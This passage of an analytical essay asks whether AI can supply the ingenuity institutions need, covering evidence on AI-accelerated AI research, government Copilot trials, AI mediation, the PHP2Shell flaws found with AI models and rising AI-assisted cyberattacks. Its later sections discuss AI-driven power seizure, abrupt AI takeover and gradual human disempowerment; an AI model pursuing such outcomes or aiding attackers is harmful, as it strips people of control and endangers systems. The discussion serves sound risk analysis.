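The extra researchers bring a burst of discoveries, but they also use up the easier ideas sooner. After about 17 years, growth is back to 1.5% and still falling. Technology by then is about 92% more advanced than at the start, compared with 20% without the extra researchers. That gain would give a society many years to deal with its problems. But to keep growth from falling, the AI workforce would have to keep expanding or improving. The debate over self-improving AI is about whether AI can drive that expansion itself.

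### Whether AI research is already speeding up

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

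The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have changed quickly, or its chief may have been more enthusiastic than its safety team. Both statements could also be true. If AI research gets harder as it advances, as research in most other fields does, the lab might need more and more AI help just to keep progressing at the same speed.

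The evidence from Anthropic suggests more acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. However, outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

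In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run, because research has other bottlenecks.

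### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI progress could soon speed up so much that years of advances take months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

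Chan and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which better AI does more and faster research, which produces still better AI. Researchers can use improved software almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This threshold can be derived from the model from Bloom and colleagues. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and doubling the software level, *A*, lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. *S* is then proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is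 proportional to *A*^(1−*β*). That rate rises over time if *β* is below 1 and falls if *β* is above 1. In this simple version, *r* equals 1/*β*.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited data, and *r* appears to be much lower in other fields. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *β* for the whole economy, more than 3, would make *r* less than one-third. Even if AI software improves explosively, medicine and engineering may not, though they could still gain from having many more researchers.

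Several other obstacles could slow the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers need computing power for experiments. If larger models require proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people, experiments and training runs still account for a fifth of the time a project takes, making everything else instantaneous would speed it up only fivefold. Chan and colleagues discuss all these obstacles and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

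In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reply that nobody has a roadmap to artificial general intelligence, and that progress may require new breakthroughs in cognitive science. They argue that if people do not know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to think the machines they build will know how. They see no basis for expecting AI companies to succeed soon.

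They overstate Chan and colleagues' position when they say it predicts full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete months-long projects by mid-2028, and say only that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. The Navier–Stokes proof is also a counterexample to the idea that machines cannot find what their makers do not know. OpenAI's researchers had a precise question and a reliable way to check answers, but they did not know how to reach the proof.

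AI research meets those conditions only in part. A researcher can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but "build a more intelligent system" is not a precise statement like a theorem. Someone has to decide which abilities matter and design tests for them, and METR found AI poor at designing tests. If that weakness persists, people will remain a bottleneck, and Hattiangadi and colleagues will have been right to expect one. But an unknown bottleneck justifies only uncertainty, so they go too far in concluding that the chance of success is tiny. On current evidence, AI is probably accelerating some AI research modestly, and an explosion is possible but unproven.

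### Technical and social ingenuity

The evidence that AI adds to the supply of technical ingenuity is strong wherever a computer can check the answer. AI can now settle questions that people had failed to settle for decades and verify software that nobody could previously afford to verify. The evidence is weaker for research that depends on choosing a good question or interpreting messy results, though models are improving at both. When ideas must be tested physically, AI can suggest more candidates, but people need to build and try them. Even Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technological progress for this reason.

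There is far less evidence that AI can supply social ingenuity. Suppose an AI produces 5,000 plans to compensate coal miners when a government closes their mines. It can calculate what each plan would cost and look for conflicts with existing law, and this work can be checked. No program can determine whether the miners will trust the government to keep paying, or whether taxpayers will think the deal is fair. The government can ask them, but it may need years to find out whether a plan works, and it cannot run thousands of trials on the same towns.

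People can't reliably check such plans either, so AI might still propose them as well as a typical adviser does. The results in mathematics and programming provide little evidence about whether it does. The closest evidence comes from Epoch's tasks and METR's philosophical arguments, which also require judgment, and people did better than AI on those.

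## Whether AI helps institutions carry out solutions

Suppose that devising a solution takes 30% of a project's time and carrying it out takes the other 70%. If AI makes the first step ten times faster, that step takes 3% of the original time and the whole project takes 73%, which makes the project only 1.37 times faster. Even if AI produced the solution instantly, the project would be only 1.43 times faster (1 ÷ 0.7).

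In general, if devising takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. The table keeps *p* at 30% and adds cases in which delivery speeds up too.

| Devising the solution | Putting it into effect | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 1.37 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 1.43 times |
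| Unchanged | Twice as fast | 1.54 times |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 2.63 times |

If devising a solution takes 30% of a project's time and delivering it takes the rest, doubling the speed of delivery saves more time than making ideas instant. But the 30% is only an example. Verifying software is nearly all devising, and if devising takes 95% of the time, making it ten times faster makes the whole project 6.9 times faster. A power line that needs ten consecutive six-month approvals is nearly all delivery. If one of the ten agencies uses AI to halve its own time, the total falls from 60 months to 57.

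### Drug approval

Drugs spend years in the delivery stage. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Most of that time goes into testing the drug in people. If finding the candidate took three years before that, a search ten times faster would cut the total from about 10.5 years to 7.8, making the whole process about 1.35 times as fast.

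Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to send regulators many more candidates, which would "jam or overload" the system unless they reform it. Suppose that regulators and hospitals can handle 100 candidates a year and AI raises the number of new ones to 150 a year. The backlog would grow by 50 a year, so after four years a new candidate would wait two years before anyone started on it.

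However, the bottleneck calculation leaves out the quality of the drug candidates. If ten of every 100 candidates now prove safe and effective, and AI raised that to 20, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if no trial went faster. More effective drugs can also shorten trials, because they can be tested on fewer patients. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

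Amodei also wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients. For slow diseases, he suggests approving drugs on early signs such as a change in the blood, which could save years. But a drug may improve a blood test result without helping the patient. Somebody has to decide how much of that risk to accept, and a mistake could harm patients. These reforms are therefore a form of social ingenuity, and some may need legislation, which Amodei says can take Congress several years.

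### Trials in government offices

The British government has run some of the largest trials of AI in office work. From September to December 2024, it gave 20,000 staff in 12 organizations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

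Staff estimated their own time savings by choosing a range of minutes in a survey, and the analysts took the middle of each range. Nobody timed the work. Only 7,115 people responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. If everyone who did not respond saved no time, the average would be about 9 minutes.

Two other trials used stronger designs. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no license, adjusting for their jobs and attitudes to AI. HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licenses at random and corrected its estimate for uneven use and survey bias, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

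| Trial | Design | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | No comparison group | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Comparison group, but users volunteered or colleagues nominated them | 19 minutes a day |
| HMRC | Random allocation | About 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day |

The better-designed studies give smaller estimates. This may be a coincidence, since the departments do different work, but it would also happen if keen volunteers overstate their savings. All three estimates also rely on staff reports.

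The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at single tasks. The department gave out 1,000 licenses, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked users to keep a diary for a week, which about a third did. It then counted time as lost if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. With this adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to wasting half an hour. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours.

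The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five colleagues work without it. The Copilot users summarized reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, but they were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. With so few people, these results are only suggestive.

Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. The department found no good evidence that the saved time had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. The evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it, though people often cite the finding as a negative result. To measure productivity, they would have had to count something the department delivers, such as export licenses or answered letters.

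A wider survey suggests that individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. Among users, 79% said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. In the European Union, 65% of respondents used generative AI, while 19% said their organization had adopted AI. They used it most for emails and documents and least for work with the public. The respondents came from an online platform whose members probably use AI more than most officials do.

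### How far newer models change the result

These trials tested assistants from 2024 and early 2025. Evaluations take so long to publish that newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time they appear. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), the same department's evaluation of another AI tool, came out in September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. METR's time horizons have grown many times longer since that trial, so a current model would probably do much better on the Excel task.

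Governments are starting to use AI agents, but comparable results for them are hard to find. Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's digital service site, reports 167 AI uses in operation, three times the earlier figure, and agents are the third most common type. The closest controlled evidence comes from corporate IT. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps administrators set the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators with the agent worked faster, and their accuracy was 48% higher on average. They seem to have left the searching to the agent and focused on checking and deciding. However, evaluators could score these tasks because they had right answers, and many government decisions don't have one.

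Better models should therefore save officials more time than Copilot did. That alone would not make services faster, because an official who writes a report in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the next committee meeting.

### How quickly institutions adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect institutions to determine how quickly AI has an effect. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each step can only go so fast, so a laboratory breakthrough may come years before it affects the economy. Although they call AI "normal", they predict that it will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did.

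Electricity is a good precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings around many small motors. A government that gives its staff Copilot and changes nothing else may be at the same early stage. Esnaashari and colleagues cite official figures showing that British public services spent two decades on digital programs, yet their productivity rose only about 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019.

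Some adoption has been much faster. In the same researchers' surveys, the share of British public employees using generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. Amodei says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, a shift that took only a few years. Those companies can test and install a change without outside approval. The British government also reports larger time savings for its own programmers, almost an hour a day, in *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

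Invention has moved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, with AI's new results in mathematics, but those results do not affect their point about institutions. Their timetable looks most plausible where a change needs new laws, new procedures or the agreement of several organizations, rather than where one organization can act alone. They present it as the most likely middle course and acknowledge that they cannot be certain.

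### Handing the work to agents

Institutions might adopt AI faster if it did the administrative work itself. Andrea Bureca, head of AI at Amazon Web Services, accepts that assistants have done little for organizations as a whole. He told a conference that the value comes from putting "AI behind the queue of work," according to Government Transformation's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government*. Agents would process each case and pass the final decision to a person. Bureca has a commercial interest, since Amazon sells such systems, but the reasoning is sound because it applies AI to the 70% of the project that better ideas do not affect.

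Suppose a caseworker spends an hour on each permit application, 50 minutes preparing the file and 10 minutes deciding. The caseworker can make eight decisions in an eight-hour day. If AI agents prepare the files, the same person can make 48. An office with a two-year backlog could clear it in months. The gain could be greatest in a poor country that has too few trained officials to run a tax system or inspect its clinics, if the country can pay for the software and has decent records for the agents to use.

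The caseworker used to learn about the case while preparing the file, so with only 10 minutes and the agent's summary, the decision may become a formality. If the caseworker spends another 20 minutes checking the agent's work, the number of decisions falls to 16 a day. This is still twice the original number, but a third of what the office would get by trusting the agent. A manager with a long queue will be tempted to drop the checks, especially if the agent is usually right.

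An applicant who is turned down wants to know why and who will hear an appeal. If an AI agent prepared the file, the official who signed it may not know the reason, and the company that built the agent has no duty to the applicant. Officials have begun to work on this problem. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) says that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for keeping them safe and trustworthy. The group's members come from several governments and write in their own names.

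Using AI agents need not reduce accountability in every case. An agent can keep a full record of what it did, which a hurried official may not, and an auditor could rerun old cases to look for bias. An office could also let agents approve straightforward applications and send every refusal to a person, since applicants rarely appeal approvals. But neighbors may object to a permit, and taxpayers to a wrongly paid benefit, so someone still needs to be accountable for approvals.

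### Helping people agree

AI can also help people who disagree find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does this for small groups discussing political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain for their paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Participants first write a short opinion, for instance on lowering the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. Participants vote on the winning statements and write criticisms, and the system drafts a new set. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

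The compromise comes mostly from the simulated election. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try the change in local elections first. If the other four all rank the local trial second, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, although it is only one person's first choice.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that participants rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The majority is modest, but the machine writes a statement in seconds, while a mediator takes minutes. Groups were also less divided afterward. Reading one another's opinions did not have this effect on its own, so the mediation seems to have helped. The first statements gave minorities weight in proportion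 to their numbers, and the revised ones gave them somewhat more.

A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), asks whether such a system could serve a whole country. Democracies struggle to combine equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion. A referendum includes everyone but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows careful discussion but includes few people. An AI mediator could in principle read millions of opinions. However, nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at its wording, so people may doubt that the result is fair. Many of those who wrote the follow-up also built the machine, so independent tests would be valuable.

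*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator in a deliberation, but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf would save time, but someone who took no part in a compromise has less reason to accept it.

Other critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that the philosopher Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A system that rewards agreement may smooth over a conflict that people need to have. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

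For the question of an ingenuity gap, the more serious limitation is that the participants did not have to give anything up. Agreeing to a paragraph on the voting age is much easier than agreeing to close the mine you work in. Tessler, Evans and colleagues begin with a harder case, the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued for 20 years over who should get scarce organs before accepting a formula that weighs ten factors. AI could have shortened the drafting and summarized the comments, but no experiment shows how much faster the people who stood to lose would have accepted the result.

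### Designing policy

Policy Synth is an open-source toolkit that helps institutions find policies. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence*, Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch (2024) describe building it to speed up their method of gathering experts online to solve public problems. Turning the experts' ideas into final recommendations had taken three to six months. Policy Synth searches the web for causes and solutions, has a language model compare solutions in pairs to rank them, and then combines and alters the best ones over many rounds.

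A 2023 test applied the Policy Synth toolkit to threats to American elections. Experts made 14 recommendations on the misuse of lawsuits and information requests, and 13 on violence. Policy Synth produced 65 proposals for each problem. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged that 8 of the 14 recommendations on misuse and 10 of the 13 on violence were each fully covered by at least one proposal. The proposals also included ideas the experts had not suggested, such as a legal defense fund for election officials.

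The test was generous. Each recommendation had 65 chances to be matched, and GPT-4's instructions allowed a proposal to do more than the recommendation required, which favors long proposals that cover many ideas. Some recommendations, such as investing in civic engagement, were also vague enough to match easily. The score measures agreement with the experts, not whether either set of ideas would protect an election.

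Newer models would probably do better, but they would still only be generating ideas. The philanthropy that commissioned the project had to choose which ideas to fund, and election offices would have to carry them out. Consulting experts can also help an institution carry out a plan, because people who helped shape it may later defend it. An institution that replaced the experts with software would get its list of ideas sooner but might have fewer allies.

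### Consent, trust and authority

AI could do a great deal for a government that is willing to act but short of staff. It is less useful to an unwilling government, where the obstacle is usually that somebody has not agreed. An AI mediator can more quickly find terms that coal miners and taxpayers might both accept, but the miners still have to agree to them, and a prediction that they would agree does not bind them.

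An AI system can earn some trust by building a record of correct predictions. If a simulation correctly predicted which of 200 new drugs would damage the liver, regulators would have a good reason to rely on it for the next one. But they need trials in people to check its predictions, so the record can grow only as fast as the trials are completed. Testing the simulation on old drugs is quicker, though its developers may have trained it on those drugs' results.

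It is harder to assure people that a government will keep its promises. Miners who doubt that the next government will keep paying them might trust a fund that already holds the money and that ministers cannot withdraw from, but a more accurate budget forecast would not reassure them. Although an AI could design such a fund, the legislature would have to put the money in it.

Authority is different because people can delegate it. A legislature could let an AI agent issue legally valid permits within fixed limits, so that the agent exercised power rather than just gave advice. That power would come from elected legislators, who could take it back as long as enough officials still knew how to do the work themselves. If each round of delegation leaves fewer such officials, people could gradually lose influence over decisions that are still formally theirs.

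## How AI creates new problems to solve

AI increases the need for ingenuity as well as the supply, because people have to deal with its side effects. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, since attackers can use the same models as defenders to find flaws.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, using an OpenAI model in an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws some weeks later, using models from both companies.

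The flaws in PHP were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could find a way to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the issue. In 2026, researchers using AI worked out how to turn such bugs into an attack, which created an urgent problem for everyone running the unchanged code.

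Writing the fixes was only part of the work. Before they were ready, the European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to take systems offline. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that the British government withdrew 32 services, mostly as a precaution while it installed the fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

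Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. In *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts afterward, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none had succeeded. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. The mass break-ins many people had feared did not happen, at least in the first weeks.

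Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. This is hard to judge because successful precautions leave few attacks to count. Whittaker thinks secrecy helped, because the biggest web hosts got the fixes before the public did, and that luck also helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Many smaller sites remained unprotected.

Calif said that it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Attackers can use the same models, though they would also need some of the same expertise.

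### Who does the repairs

AI has been "both a help and a burden" to the PHP Foundation, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The number of proposed changes to PHP nearly doubled in a year without a matching rise in contributors, and Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's executive director, says that experienced people still have to judge proposed code and defect reports. Barron is the foundation's only full-time employee. It also has 14 contractors, mostly part-time, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026).

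This is an example of what Homer-Dixon calls market failure. Companies around the world depend on PHP, but each can use it without paying, so too few of them support the people who maintain it. The shortage is mostly of money and organization, and better models will not end it unless somebody pays for the rest of the work.

Some people had begun to act before October. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team, funded by a Linux Foundation grant, with a full-time lead for six months. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* says one reason for the team was the pressure that AI-generated reports of flaws put on maintainers, many of them volunteers. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber program for defenders who lack resources. That should help them find flaws and write fixes, but somebody still has to check and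 install the fixes.

### More attacks and riskier repairs

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Most victims therefore needed to apply existing ideas sooner.

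Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. The PHP flaws cannot explain much of the increase, because the count ended five days before the fixes came out. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the regulator's total does not show how many did. Companies may also have become better at noticing and reporting breaches.

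Repairing software flaws can also cause problems. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. However, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

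### When faster searching helps defenders

Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how long repairs take. Suppose that defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of *d* per year, that attackers find it at a rate of *a*, and that a repair takes *T* years to write and install. If each side is equally likely to find the flaw at any moment until it does, the chance that attackers find it before the repair is finished is

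1 − [*d* ÷ (*d* + *a*)] × *e*^(−*aT*).

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the last term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it while defenders repair it. The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | Defenders' average search | Attackers' average search | Repair | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 years | 20 years | 6 months | 22% |
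| AI speeds up defenders' search tenfold | 6 months | 20 years | 6 months | 5% |
| AI speeds up both searches tenfold | 6 months | 2 years | 6 months | 38% |
| AI speeds up both searches and repair tenfold | 6 months | 2 years | 18 days | 22% |

The risk falls sharply if only defenders have the better tool, but it rises if both sides have it and repairs take as long as before, even though defenders still search four times as fast as attackers. This supports giving defenders early access to new models, a head start that OpenAI calls a "Defender's Window". It also shows why a foundation with one full-time employee is a serious weakness.

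The calculation leaves out an important advantage for defenders. Once they repair a flaw everywhere, it is gone for good, so AI could gradually make old software much safer. AI-written security proofs can also rule out some kinds of flaws. But programmers keep writing new code, and a single remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. In the PHP case, defenders probably benefited overall, since they fixed two flaws that had existed for over a decade and the known damage was small. The next case could turn out worse for them if the flaws are easier to exploit.

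### Why laws lag behind AI

Lawmakers face a similar timing problem. In June 2026, Amodei argued that AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress may take to pass a law. He accepts that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

Earlier laws might not have solved the problem. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so detailed rules could have imposed useless work and missed the main risks. He says the company had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policies, where most of the effort can go to fixed requirements that turn out to matter little. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.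 Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. He worries that policymakers' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

AI might advance a long way before a law to oversee it takes effect. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). METR puts the doubling time for the length of task AI can complete at 3.6 months. If that trend held, the length would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A model that can now complete 27-hour tasks would have a successor that could complete 864-hour tasks, or about five months of full-time work. Any time Congress spent debating the bill would add to the 18 months.

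The trend may not hold, and it may not apply outside software. A law can also stay useful as AI improves. An evaluator based inside an AI company can examine whatever model it builds next, whereas a rule that lists particular dangers may soon be out of date. Anthropic's proposal applies to models that use more than a set amount of computing power, and that threshold could also become outdated quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. A fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

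Amodei thinks policymakers are now unusually willing to act, because the risks are visible and the public is worried. He may be right, but a legislature that hurries can make mistakes that take years to correct. Lawmakers could instead pass a short law that lets an agency update its own rules, though the agency would need expert staff and somebody to supervise it.

### Homer-Dixon on AI

The phrase about AI making the world's complexity explode comes from the description of Homer-Dixon's episode on the podcast AI and You. People sometimes credit him with that view, but his own comments on AI have been more specific.

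In an interview that the Cascade Institute published as *Crisis and resilience*, Homer-Dixon said that AI speeds up "epistemic fragmentation", in which people retreat into separate versions of reality. AI lets anyone manufacture evidence for a false story and use it against opponents, so he expects it to worsen polarization. This would widen the ingenuity gap, because governments would need more social ingenuity to settle disputes and would find it harder to supply when people no longer agreed on basic facts. The Habermas Machine suggests that AI can also bring people closer together, but its users had volunteered to discuss a question calmly, which is not how most political arguments start.

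Homer-Dixon also doubts that AI will supply the ingenuity that is most lacking. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), he says people are very good at making laptops and phones but bad at problems that require large numbers of people to act together, such as climate change. Since AI learns from existing human knowledge, he expects it to have the same imbalance.

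This argument is too hasty. AI has already proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so its training material does not strictly limit what it can discover. But Homer-Dixon's conclusion may still be right, because answers to social problems are seldom easy to check. He also speaks of an "explosion in possible futures" and expects some of them to be good, including some that AI makes possible.

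### Overloaded institutions

*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) argues that AI is overwhelming people and institutions with information and complexity. Officials have to understand opaque systems, respond to job losses and tell real evidence from fabricated. When they cannot keep up, they regulate AI badly or leave it to the market. Poorly regulated AI then adds to the overload, and the cycle repeats.

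Lahlou thinks AI can also relieve the overload by filtering and summarizing information. Imagine that an agency consults the public on a new rule and normally gets 500 letters. If AI helps people send 50,000, the agency can use AI to reduce them to a ten-page summary, and its staff will spend no more time reading than before. But they will have the new problem of finding out how many of the letters express a real person's views. The increase may come from more citizens taking part, or from a few companies sending thousands of letters each.

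The paper reviews existing research and does not measure overload across a society, so it cannot show whether institutions are more overloaded than they used to be, or how much of any increase is due to AI. The feedback loop it describes is plausible, but should be weakest where an agency has its own experts and the power to make companies explain their systems.

### Many challenges at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Society would then face many difficult decisions close together, for example about new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and whether some AI systems deserve rights. At ten times the usual pace, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to about 31 hours, but people would still need to sleep, consult experts and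 persuade one another.

The AI causing these problems could also help solve them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that society can leave some challenges until better AI is available. But they argue that others will arrive before that AI does, or will need early action because whoever gains power first may be able to keep it.

Their scenario depends on technology in general accelerating, and there is much less evidence for that than for progress in AI software. If the need for factories, laboratories and clinical trials slows useful inventions, it should slow many harmful ones too. But cyberattacks and faked evidence need none of these, so those problems could arrive quickly even if the rest of the century's technology did not.

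### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could grow even if AI solved every problem people gave it. Governments and companies currently need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, which gives people some power over them. If AI does more of the work, that power weakens. Each step can make sense by itself, because a company that replaces an employee with cheaper software gains an advantage, and its rivals have to follow. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* contrasts this gradual loss of power with an abrupt takeover by AI, which gets more attention.

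Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government that gets its revenue from oil depends less on taxpayers and often has less reason to listen to them. Some oil-rich countries are still well-run democracies, so institutions can protect people's influence even when the state does not need their money. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that societies should build such protections before they need them.

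Voters could, for instance, tax AI companies and share the proceeds, or require that humans make certain decisions. Designing rules that last would take social ingenuity, and people would have to do it while they still had enough influence to get them adopted. Kulveit and colleagues set out a plausible mechanism, but nobody yet has good evidence of how fast it works or whether ordinary politics would stop it.

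### Adapting to AI

People have often adapted to dangerous technologies. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrian accidents in Britain, which rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. They urge governments to plan for this kind of adaptation instead of relying only on controls over which AI systems companies build and release. They argue that those controls will become harder to enforce as more people can afford to train powerful models.

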